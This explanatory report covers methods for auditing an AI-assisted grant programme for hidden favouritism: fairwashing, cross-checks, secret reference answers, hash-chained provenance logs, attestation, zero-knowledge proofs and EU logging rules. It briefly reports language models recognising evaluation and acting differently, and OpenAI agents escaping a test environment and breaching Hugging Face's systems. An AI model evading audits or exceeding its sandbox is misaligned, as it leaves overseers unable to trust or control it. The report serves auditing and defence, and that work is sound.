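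In a local scheme, the person responsible is more likely to have access to the programme's prompts and records than to an AI company's training systems. A second model given the same altered prompt may also favour the family, in which case comparing the two models won't reveal the favouritism. The auditor should therefore change one part at a time. If the family's approvals disappear when the auditor replaces only the model, the cause is probably the model or how the programme trained it. If they disappear when the auditor keeps the model and restores the approved prompt, the altered prompt is the likely cause.

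## Systems that behave differently under audit

Every test described so far assumes that the auditor is examining the system that decides real applications. If the grant programme hands over a clean copy of its model, an identity-swap test on that copy will find no favouritism, however strongly the live system favours the family. Researchers use "fairwashing" to mean showing auditors a compliant system while giving users a different one.

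Volkswagen's diesel software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only then, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis. EPA then told manufacturers that it would no longer rely only on laboratory tests, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015).

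Wisconsin's lottery machines ran a different file from the one a laboratory had approved. Evidence about online platforms is less clear. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that was criticised because the algorithm behaved differently before and during the research. That doesn't prove deception, since companies change their algorithms for many reasons. A language model may even behave differently under audit without anyone changing it. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which such models often recognised that they were being evaluated.

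### Comparing audit answers with real decisions

An auditor who sees only the audit interface can't detect a careful deception. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a short argument. The platform knows the auditor's queries and fairness measure, so it can choose answers that pass, and the auditor has nothing to check them against. More queries don't help, because the same platform answers them.

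An auditor can compare a platform's audit answers with data that the platform doesn't control, such as the decisions that ordinary users receive. The auditor queries the audit interface, collects a smaller number of real decisions, matches each one to an audit answer and counts the mismatches. One test checks whether the audit answers are fair, and another checks whether there are more mismatches than an honest platform would be expected to produce. Keeping the verdicts separate is useful because unfairness and concealment may call for different legal responses.

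If the two sources should match exactly, a single mismatch is enough. Often they don't. A recruitment tool's audit interface may have a field for gender, for example, while the public form has only a name. The auditor then has to guess the gender, and wrong guesses produce innocent mismatches. If the matching is right with probability p, and the platform has altered a share γ of the answers, the probability of a mismatch in one comparison is:

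q = γ × p + (1 − γ) × (1 − p)

The researchers simulated such an audit on UCI Adult, a census dataset, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model gave women the favourable prediction at 0.24 times the men's rate. The simulated platform hid this by changing 32% of women's unfavourable results in the audit interface, roughly the minimum needed to pass the four-fifths rule. Guessing gender from first names was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, and 100% of the time with about 340.

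An honest platform would produce about seven mismatches in 127 checks, and more than 12 would be suspicious at the 5% level. If the platform had altered 32% of all the answers, the formula would give about 43 mismatches, and detection would be almost certain. The reported detection rate of 70% is lower, perhaps because the platform altered only women's results, so many of the cross-checks could not reveal anything.

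The auditor has to measure p without the platform's help. If the platform persuaded the auditor that a third of honest comparisons fail to match, 43 mismatches would look normal. The method also fails if the platform recognises the auditor on the public interface and gives special answers there too.

A grant auditor could ask a few hundred applicants for their files and decision letters, then run the same files through the audit interface. The auditor would not have to guess anyone's gender, but would still have to allow for the noise floor if the system used a language model.

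### Keeping the reference answers secret

An auditor who can't collect real decisions can instead collect files with known correct answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues study this approach. A platform that alters its answers to close a gap between groups will usually get some of them wrong, which raises its error rate.

Suppose the grant auditor submits 1,000 regraded files, half from group A, whose approval rate is nine points below everyone else's. The programme's real model gets 100 of the files wrong. To hide the gap, the programme could approve another 45 files from group A, which might raise the errors to 145. The error count of a system that behaved the same under audit would typically vary by only about nine, so 145 would look implausible.

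This audit works only if the programme has no access to the reference answers. If it did, it could approve the files it had wrongly refused in group A and refuse those it had wrongly approved elsewhere. The gap would shrink and the programme would look more accurate than it is. The researchers prove that a platform that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that seem both fair and honest. A public dataset is therefore a poor choice.

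Platforms can still deceive auditors when answers are secret. In experiments with US employment data and photographs of celebrities, simulated platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 files to 5,000, the gap a platform could hide fell to zero in only one of four settings, judging whether a person in a photograph was smiling. In harder tasks, honest models make enough mistakes that some altered answers can pass for ordinary errors. Assessing grant applications is probably one of the harder tasks, because experts often disagree about them.

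*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes adding a few "canaries" to the audit. These are queries whose answers the auditor already has from another source, such as the provider's public interface. If a platform alters answers without knowing which are canaries, its chance of altering at least one canary is calculated the same way as the chance that a random sample includes one of the family's files. With 50 canaries among the 1,000 grant files and 45 altered answers, that chance is about 90%. The paper also shows that a platform has to alter fewer answers when one group is small. If the auditor had drawn the 1,000 files at random, only about 100 would come from group A. The platform could then close the gap by altering nine answers, with only a 36% chance of altering a canary.

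### Choosing queries that outlast the audit

An organisation may also answer honestly and then change its model after the audit. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, choose queries so that any later model that gives the same answers must have nearly the same group gap. The auditor can repeat the queries at any time to check that the answers haven't changed.

Suppose the programme approves every company whose turnover is above a cut-off, and the auditor knows the rule but not the cut-off. The auditor can find the cut-off among 100,000 possible values with 17 queries by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. Any other cut-off would change the answer to at least one of those queries. Random queries might estimate today's gap well but still be consistent with a wide range of cut-offs, any of which the programme could use tomorrow.

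For more complicated models, the method considers every model that fits the answers so far and picks queries that narrow the range of their gaps. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if:

|gap(h) − estimate| ≤ ε, for every model h that fits the recorded answers

Finding the best possible queries takes too much computation, so Yan and Zhang developed an approximation. They tested it with 20 to 120 queries on a criminal-justice dataset and a student-performance dataset. It left a smaller range of possible gaps than random sampling at every number of queries.

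The auditor has to know what kind of model the organisation uses, and the model can't be too flexible. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a model could fit any set of answers, no choice of queries protects better than random sampling. The range of possible gaps is then:

range = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of everyone else queried)

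The range starts with a width of 2 because the difference between the groups' approval rates can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Querying a tenth of each group narrows it only to 1.8. In experiments, some models based on decision trees came close to this worst case on two of three datasets, while linear models were much harder to manipulate on the larger datasets. The method might therefore suit a simple points system, but it offers little protection with a large language model.

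### Model access, queries and computing power

Auditors can also ask to see more of the model. Goyal and colleagues measured how much this helps, compared with more queries or a larger auditing model, in three tasks: estimating gaps between groups, detecting altered answers and detecting lies by language models. They altered answers by replacing a model's response to one input with its response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision but look plausible.

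| Task | More model access | More queries or examples | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a group gap | Error falls by 1 to 3 points | Error falls by 4 to 10 points, given a fairly large auditing model | Error falls by 2 to 10 points |
| Detecting altered answers | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | First internal layer adds 0.13 to AUC | Adds about 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

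The detector of altered answers did no better than guessing when it saw only the decisions, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it used. An approval looks the same whichever file produced it. Internal activations helped because they retain traces of the input that the model actually processed.

In lie detection, more examples partly made up for less access. An auditor with 3,000 conversations and no internal access reached an AUC of 0.90, close to the 0.92 achieved with 100 conversations and access to one internal layer. Combining the 3,000 conversations with access to the layer raised the AUC to 0.98. But detectors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training data.

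The altered-answer results come from small classifiers with five inputs, and an AUC of 0.69 is too low to pick out a few files among thousands. The test looks for answers that don't match their inputs, so it won't work if the programme gives the auditor a complete clean copy of the model. Every answer and activation from that copy will be consistent, and deeper access to it won't reveal the substitution. Cryptographic proof of which model made a decision addresses this problem more directly.

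Auditors may get much less access than in these experiments. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

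### Deception about a few companies

The methods for comparing sources, checking secret answers and choosing lasting queries all protect estimates of group gaps, but they do much less against narrow favouritism. If an auditor cross-checks 127 randomly chosen grant decisions, the chance that they include any of the family's twenty is about 1.3%. With 340, it is about 3.3%. The clean copy and the live system will give the same decisions for everyone else, and checking the clean copy against secret reference answers will show that it is accurate.

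Even a manipulation-proof gap gives no protection here. Godinot and colleagues analyse a "dictionary" model, which memorises answers for a limited number of cases and gives everyone else the same default answer. An exception list works much the same way. By their formula, if the list has room for twenty approvals, the possible gaps span only about 0.11 percentage points. The auditor would know the gap almost exactly, but the list could still include any company the auditor hadn't queried.

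Comparing audit results with the grants the programme paid is much more useful if the auditor runs all 200,000 original applications through the audit interface instead of a sample. If the audit copy lacks the exception for the family's companies, it will refuse them even though bank records show that they received money. If someone leaves the exception in the audit copy to avoid these mismatches, an identity-swap test may find it.

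Random variation in a language model's outputs could produce thousands of innocent mismatches, so the auditor would have to group them by owner. The auditor should also use the documents applicants submitted, because a clean model will approve the family if someone has already inflated its turnover in the database.

### Unannounced applications

The closest equivalent to the EPA's road tests is to submit applications through the ordinary form without warning. Current rules often prevent this because, according to Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend that the law guarantee auditors access to public interfaces as well as special audit interfaces.

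An unannounced application from an ordinary company can show whether the live system gives the same result as the audit copy, but it won't activate an exception for the family. Applying in the family's name might activate it, but that would mean impersonating a real company, which could be a crime.

The auditor can avoid this by copying the family's approved applications and submitting them under the names of unconnected companies that have agreed to help. If each application has a 0.2 chance of approval on its merits, about four of the twenty copies should be approved, whereas all twenty originals were. The test would also detect favouritism by officials or clerks, because they have no reason to help a stranger.

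Such a result would show that something outside the files matters, but not what it is. The family may have earned points for earlier projects, or the programme may have tightened its criteria since the original decisions. The auditor can submit copies of other approved applications at the same time and see how many also fail. The copies need some rewording, or a check for duplicates may reject them.

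Test applications contain false statements to a public body, so the auditor needs written legal authority. An outside office can hold a sealed list of the test applications, which protects the people who help with the test from accusations of fraud and ensures that no test application is paid. If the programme has a cap per region, a successful test application could displace a real applicant, so someone has to remove it before the final ranking. Staff also spend time on every file. They could handle twenty test applications among 200,000, but not enough to produce the half a million scores that a large identity-swap test can require.

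Researchers without official authority have fewer options. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher warn in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025) that auditors who rely on workarounds because they lack proper access risk legal retaliation from the organisations they study.

### Identity data and privacy rules

An auditor looking for a favoured family needs company owners' names, addresses and bank accounts to link the family's companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, including company owners and directors, and its data minimisation principle limits sharing to what a purpose requires. The auditor should therefore explain why they need names when requesting the data, since an audit that only measures a gap between regions doesn't require them.

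Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits with different kinds of restricted data. Auditors could still measure group fairness accurately from aggregate statistics protected by differential privacy, which usually adds random noise to hide each individual's contribution. Incomplete individual records made auditors more likely to underestimate disparities. Synthetic data, which imitates the patterns in real records, also tended to hide disparities.

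Even the successful method is unsuitable for detecting narrow favouritism. One common form of differential privacy adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε to each count, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14. Noise of that size changes the approval rate for group A's 20,000 applicants by only 0.07 percentage points, but it could easily obscure the twenty approvals at the family's address. Synthetic data is even less suitable because it may contain no record of the family.

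Consistent codes are a partial solution. If the programme gives each owner, address and bank account its own code and uses that code wherever the item appears, the auditor can search for improbable groups without seeing names. But the auditor can't compare the codes with a list of officials' relatives or an ownership register. Someone has to match the real names first, and a dishonest employee could leave out the important links.

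Zaccour and colleagues favour secure data environments, in which auditors analyse complete records remotely or run calculations without seeing the data directly. A grant auditor could match names there and export only the cases that need investigation. Zaccour and colleagues also note that financial auditors have a legal right to information, while AI has no equivalent regulated audit authorities. Even with such a right, the auditor would still depend on the programme to load the correct records, so the auditor should check some of them against documents from applicants, banks and public registers.

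## Provenance logs and proof of which system decided

An auditor needs to know that the grant programme's records are complete and that nobody has changed them since the decisions. A provenance log can provide much of that assurance by recording where the data, model, rules and decisions came from, who changed them and when. The programme has to start the log before the first decision.

### What to record

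To reconstruct a decision, the auditor needs everything that could have affected it.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The application exactly as received, with the register data looked up for it | Figures that someone edited after submission |
| Hash of the model file, training run and dataset version | A substituted model |
| Rules, threshold and exception list in force | An added exception |
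| Full prompt and every retrieved document | Text that someone inserted for one afternoon |
| Random seed, model settings, software and hardware versions | A grade that the recorded system doesn't reproduce |
| Raw output, extracted score and final outcome | An outcome that contradicts the score |
| Each override, with the official's name and reasons | Unexplained help for related companies |
| Each change to any of these, with who requested and who approved it | The people to question |

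As in the lottery draws, the seed determines the random choices, so reusing it with the same settings should reproduce them.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for each training run, so engineers can trace unwanted behaviour back to the training data. Identifiers also save space, because the programme can store each model and standing prompt once and refer to it in every entry. If an application and its attachments take two megabytes, a year's 200,000 files need about 400 gigabytes, which fits on one disk.

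Organisations may keep weaker records of what people did than of what their AI systems did. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams often treat an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It wants evidence of a named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

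The log also has to be complete. The programme can number applications as they arrive and compare the numbers with its payments. A payment without a log entry would mean that someone had bypassed either the decision system or the log.

### A three-entry hash chain

A log is little use if an administrator can rewrite it without leaving a trace. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always has the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

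An altered file can easily be made to match a simple checksum. If the altered Hot Lotto file really had the same checksum as the legitimate one, a modern hash would still have distinguished them, but an independent machine would have had to calculate it, because a compromised one could report any value.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on its contents and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

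A toy hash function shows what happens when someone alters a log entry. Each entry is a four-digit number, with two digits for the application and two for its score. To hash an entry, the function adds the previous hash, squares the sum and keeps the last four digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous hash.

Application 17 scored 41, so its entry is 1741. Squaring this gives 3,031,081, and the hash is the last four digits, 1081. Application 18 scored 72, so the next hash comes from (1081 + 1872)², which is 8,720,209. Suppose someone later changes the first score to 81.

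| Entry | Original hash | Recalculated hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Application 17, score 41 (later 81) | 1081 | 1961 |
| Application 18, score 72 | 0209 | 1889 |
| Application 19, score 55 | 2896 | 6336 |

An auditor who recalculates the first hash gets 1961, but the log contains 1081. If the person who made the change also replaces that hash, the second one no longer matches, and so on to the end. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all three hashes and produce a consistent chain, but its last hash will be 6336, and an auditor who wrote down the original last hash, 2896, will notice the difference.

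The toy function has only 10,000 possible values, so someone could also quickly search for a false entry that fits, which is infeasible with SHA-256.

### Merkle trees, witnesses and signed models

To check one entry against the last hash in a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The programme hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, called the root. With four entries, the root is:

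root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

Someone who holds entry 3 needs only two other values, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), to check that it is in the tree. A tree with 200,000 entries has 18 levels, so 18 hashes (576 bytes) are enough. The programme could send each applicant a receipt containing their own entry and these hashes. The applicant could then confirm that the log contains their application as submitted, without seeing anyone else's. Each entry needs to include a long random number; otherwise, an applicant could guess a neighbour's entry and test the guess against its hash.

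Receipts protect applicants only if everyone has the same root. A dishonest programme could show one log to applicants and another to auditors. Outside witnesses, such as the national audit office and a university, prevent this by receiving the root every day, checking that the new tree extends the old one, and publishing the root with their signatures. Web browsers rely on a similar arrangement, Certificate Transparency, to help expose fraudulent website certificates. The company Surety used the *New York Times* as its witness, printing hashes there from 1995.

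If witnesses receive the root once a day, someone can rewrite that day's entries before it goes out. Sending it more often leaves less time to do this. Sending the root to witnesses doesn't keep the underlying files safe, so the programme also needs copies that its own administrators can't delete.

Model files need similar protection. A supplier or internal review team can sign a model's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Each time the decision system loads the model, it checks the signature and writes the hash to the log. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. A valid signature proves that the key's holder signed this exact file, but the model could still have favouritism built into it.

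### Replaying a decision

Replay means running a past case through the recorded version of the system to check whether it makes the same decision. A conventional scoring model should reproduce the original result exactly, or almost exactly. At 1,000 files a second, the programme could replay the whole year in under four minutes. Any mismatch needs an explanation, because either the log is incomplete or something outside the recorded system affected the decision.

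Language models are harder to replay. Their output may vary even when the programme removes randomness by always taking the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions.

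Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one question to a large model 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged when a tiny difference in the calculations changed one token. With software that kept the order of calculations fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. For grants, exact replay is probably worth a run time about 60% longer.

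If the programme uses ordinary software, the auditor can instead replay a case many times. Suppose a family company's application passes in 2 of 20 replays. The original approval may have been luck. But if all 20 of the family's applications were approved, and each has only about a 10% chance of passing on replay, luck is not a credible explanation.

The auditor can also check the recorded answer without generating it again, by feeding it through the model and examining the activations at each token. Small rounding differences can't build up into a different text, because the text is fixed. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) stores a compact fingerprint of these activations. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so 200,000 assessments of 600 tokens would need about one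 gigabyte.

All of these methods require the original model. If the programme rents a model over the internet and the supplier retires it, replay becomes impossible. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep every version for as long as anyone can challenge a grant.

### Committing to the rule in advance

Replay shows that a recorded rule produces a recorded decision, but the programme might have written the rule after seeing who applied. Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a cryptographic commitment to rule this out. Before applications open, the programme publishes:

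c = H(rule, r)

Here "rule" includes the model, threshold, prompt and exception list, and r is a long random number. The value c reveals nothing useful about the rule, so applicants can't use it to game the system. The programme can't later produce a different rule that matches c. An auditor or court can ask for the rule and r in confidence, recalculate c from them and replay the decisions.

Kroll and colleagues call their aim procedural regularity, meaning that each applicant should know that the programme used the same procedure for everyone and that nobody designed it to disadvantage them in particular. A commitment fixes the procedure in advance, but someone still has to inspect the procedure for a clause aimed at one applicant.

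Random choices need similar protection, because an official who picks the seed could keep trying seeds until a friend wins. The programme can commit to a secret number before the deadline and combine it with a public random number drawn afterwards. The combined seed is unpredictable as long as the programme can't influence the public draw. Kroll and colleagues use the US visa lottery to illustrate how a government could make a draw verifiable.

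Commitments take little time to make, because hashing even a large model file typically takes seconds or minutes and the programme does it once per version. An honest correction in the middle of a funding round is more inconvenient, because it requires a new commitment and a public explanation.

### Hardware attestation

A commitment identifies the rule the programme should use, while hardware attestation can show which software a machine ran. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's administrator can't normally read or alter. The processor hashes the software it loads there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If that software also hashes the model, application and result, the signed statement can link all of them to one decision. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those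 of the approved versions.

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues (2025) measured how much these protections slow language models. On Nvidia H100 graphics processors, throughput fell by 4% to 8%, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. On ordinary Intel processors, throughput fell by less than 10% and responses took up to 20% longer. If scoring 200,000 applications normally costs $2,000, the slowdown on the H100 would add roughly $80 to $175.

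Attestation is weaker against someone who can open the machine. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix, describes an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys and forge attestations. An employee with access to the server room might be able to do this, though an outsider on the internet couldn't. The programme can reduce the risk by having an independent data centre host the machine.

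The signed statement also covers only what runs inside the protected area. If the exception list is on a different server, the list can override a score after it is signed, and the signature on that score will still be valid. The programme therefore has to put the threshold and exceptions inside the protected area too, and have the payment system reject any decision without a valid signature.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

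A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For the grant programme, the statement would be:

"I know parameters w that match the published commitment c, and f(x, w) = s."

An applicant could verify that the committed model gave their file x the score s, without seeing the parameters or trusting the programme's hardware.

The program that makes the proof first turns the model's calculation into a large set of equations. It commits to the intermediate values and then answers random checks, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it, as with matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work. To test whether A × B = C, a verifier can choose a random list of numbers, v, and compare A × (B × v) with C × v. For matrices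 with 4,000 rows and columns, the full product takes 64 billion multiplications by the standard method, while the check takes 48 million. Real proof systems add steps so that the verifier doesn't have to see the matrices.

Making the proof costs much more than running the model. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports proving a result from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in under 25 seconds. At that speed, one machine would need about 58 days to make 200,000 proofs, and GPT-2 is far too weak to assess grants. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), which converts many kinds of model into provable form, needed roughly 20 minutes for a model with six billion parameters. On a server that costs $3 an hour, that is about $1 per decision, or $200,000 for the year's applications. Producing the scores, at one cent each, would cost $2,000.

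Specialised methods can be faster. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) had already used *zkLLM* to prove a result from a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The computation required has been falling quickly, so these figures probably overstate what a programme would need today, but leading language models are much larger than the models in these tests. A proof for a conventional scoring model with fifty weights should take little enough computation that a programme could make one for every applicant.

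A programme with a large model can limit proofs to disputed cases. It commits to the model and logs every result. If the auditor later names 100 applications flagged by a search of the records, the proofs take about 33 hours at 20 minutes each.

| Method | What it establishes | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The programme fixed the rule before it saw the applications | Seconds or minutes per version | Someone has to open the commitment and replay decisions |
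| Attestation | Which software and model a machine ran | 4% to 8% less work on H100 processors | Physical access to the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gave this score to this input | 25 seconds for GPT-2; about 20 minutes for six billion parameters | Cost for large models |

Proof systems usually replace a model's ordinary arithmetic with a whole-number approximation, which can change a score slightly. The programme should use this approximate version to make its decisions. Otherwise, the original model might refuse a borderline applicant whom the approximate version approves, and a valid proof would contradict the actual decision.

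### Tampering that leaves the records intact

If the grant programme adopts all of these measures and the family reports twice its real turnover, the log will preserve the false figure, and a zero-knowledge proof will confirm that the model calculated the score correctly from it. As with the false dialysis reports in Göttingen, only a source outside the log can reveal the lie. Logging data as early as possible helps, because it keeps staff from changing a figure between its arrival and its first hash.

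A change can also pass every official step and still have a corrupt purpose. A manager might propose extra points for "strategic regional suppliers", define the term so narrowly that only the family's companies qualify, and obtain the required approval. The log will contain the manager's name, the date and the stated reason. These details are useful once someone suspects the manager, but until then the entry looks like any other policy change. The auditor can find out who benefited by comparing decisions with and without the new rule, as with a model update.

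Similarly, if the model already favours the family when the programme publishes c, the commitment guarantees that the favouritism lasts for the whole round. A commitment therefore works best after the auditor has run an identity-swap test and searched for planted exceptions, because it then ensures that the tested version makes the decisions.

A log is not a deterrent unless someone reads it. A programme that makes 50 changes a week to its prompts, rules and software will make 2,600 in a year, and one person spending 20 minutes on each would need about 870 hours to review them. Software can pick out changes that mention particular companies, addresses or account numbers, but a narrow definition such as "strategic regional suppliers" mentions none of these. Even a suspicious entry may not prove much, as Bulgaria's auditors found.

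### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release and overseeing its operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

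Other high-risk systems have no such list. Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents or random seeds, and it doesn't require a hash chain or any other protection against rewriting. A supplier could plausibly comply with a log that an administrator can edit.

Companies that supply high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Six months is very short for detecting narrow favouritism, which can go unnoticed for years, as it did in the Hot Lotto case. A grant programme could reasonably argue that its purpose requires it to keep logs for as long as it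 can reclaim the money.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them in July through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| High-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and individuals' credit scores | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
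| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The duties apply to other systems already in use before the relevant start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that introduced a CV-screening tool in 2026 and never significantly redesigned it would not have to comply. The grant programme might not have to either, because its applicants are companies and the parts of Annex III on public benefits and credit concern individuals.

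The amendment also strengthens the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises some AI systems directly. The Office can fine operators of those systems for supplying misleading information. It can also order them to provide access and keep relevant documents, but such an order can't recover logs they have already deleted.

### Rowicz and Poland's court draw

A dispute over the software that assigns cases in Polish courts reached the EU's Court of Justice. The Minister of Justice developed the software, a random draw system called SLPS, which operates under the minister's own regulation. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* explains that the ministry does not publish the source code, so neither judges nor parties can check how the algorithm works or how easily someone could manipulate it.

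The dispute began when the college of the Warsaw Regional Court, a panel that helps run the court, released a judge from cases she already had. SLPS then drew a replacement. The court that referred the case said the college had no legal grounds for releasing her. It asked whether a court with the new judge was still an independent tribunal established by law. It also raised the secret source code, the minister's role, and the fact that the judge had no way to challenge the reassignment.

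EU Law Radar argued that parties who can't inspect the code have to trust that the draw of judges is fair. It also pointed out that a random draw can hide an irregular step before it. If someone improperly removes the first judge, the choice of the second will still look random. A provenance log that covers only the draw would miss the removal.

Advocate General Spielmann, who advised the Court, gave his opinion on 19 March 2026. He accepted random allocation by software if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. He objected to laws that let a college withdraw cases without set criteria or stated reasons. In his view, the judge did not need a separate right of appeal, as long as a court could review the reassignment during the case. He did not propose a general duty to publish source code.

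The Court gave its judgment on 15 October 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the Court held that a court formed by random draw after a judge is released at her own request counts as an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, even if the judge has no specific means of challenging the reassignment. The Court also said that SLPS should operate under transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference.

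Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process was fair. Even if Poland's ministry published the SLPS code, litigants couldn't tell whether the same code had run on the ministry's server the day their case was assigned. The ministry could provide better evidence by committing to each version of the software, taking part of the seed from a public random draw, and giving every party a receipt that outside witnesses can verify. If a case is reassigned, the log should also record the college's decision to release the first judge and its reasons.

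## Controls on insiders

The person most likely to tamper with the grant programme already works on it, whether as a developer, data clerk, administrator, supplier's engineer or senior official. An outsider would have to break in and then find out which setting decides a particular application. Eddie Tipton rigged a lottery while running its security, and xAI blamed an employee for an unauthorised line in Grok's prompt. Logging can't stop an administrator who has permission to edit the exception list from adding a company to it, though it can record the change.

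Insiders rarely need much technical skill. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), produced for Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, used Secret Service case files to examine 80 frauds against US banks and other organisations. Insiders committed 67 of them. In 57 of the 80 cases, the perpetrator used access that the organisation had granted at some point, or got round a procedure by non-technical means. Only six perpetrators held technical jobs. One loan processor, who had full rights to change loan records, increased her own loans and withdrew the difference. She had taken about $112,000 by the time auditors noticed that documents were missing.

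One of the technical cases closely resembles tampering with an exception list. A credit card company awarded points for spending, but its software excluded corporate accounts. The lead developer guessed a colleague's password, bypassed this exclusion and linked his own accounts to those of several companies. He collected about 46 million points and converted $300,000 worth into cash before the company's investigators caught him.

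In the grant programme, different people can reach each of the six places where someone could alter a decision.

| Place | Who can normally change it | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Input record | Intake clerks, database administrators | No edits after the deadline without a second person |
| Training data and labels | Data scientists, officials whose decisions become labels | Approval of each dataset version |
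| Model parameters | Engineers, the supplier | Someone other than the trainer releases the model |
| Rules, thresholds and exception lists | Developers, policy managers | Approval from outside the team |
| Prompts and retrieved documents | Developers, sometimes ordinary office staff | The same approval as for code |
| Stored results and overrides | Caseworkers, administrators, senior officials | A register that an independent reviewer reads |

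### How organisations discover insider fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about fraud that people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Each is the largest case that one examiner investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| | ACFE | Cummings and colleagues |
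|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Median of 12 months | Average of almost 32 months |
| Time by position | 8 months for employees, 14 for managers, 23 for owners and executives | 18 months for non-managers, 33 for managers |
| Most common means of discovery | Tips, 43% | Audits, 41% of cases with a known means |
| Discovery by software | 3% | 6% |
| More than one perpetrator | 49% | 16% |

The figures differ partly because the studies count differently. A few very long frauds raise an average much more than a median. Asking examiners for their largest case also favours frauds with several participants, which cause bigger losses. In ACFE's data, the median loss was $324,000 with three or more perpetrators and $55,000 with one. In the United States and Canada, 33% of ACFE's cases had more than one perpetrator.

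Software found few frauds in either study. In ACFE's study, the frauds that automated monitoring discovered had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 12 for those discovered through tips. Monitoring may be faster, or it may catch only the frauds that are easy to notice.

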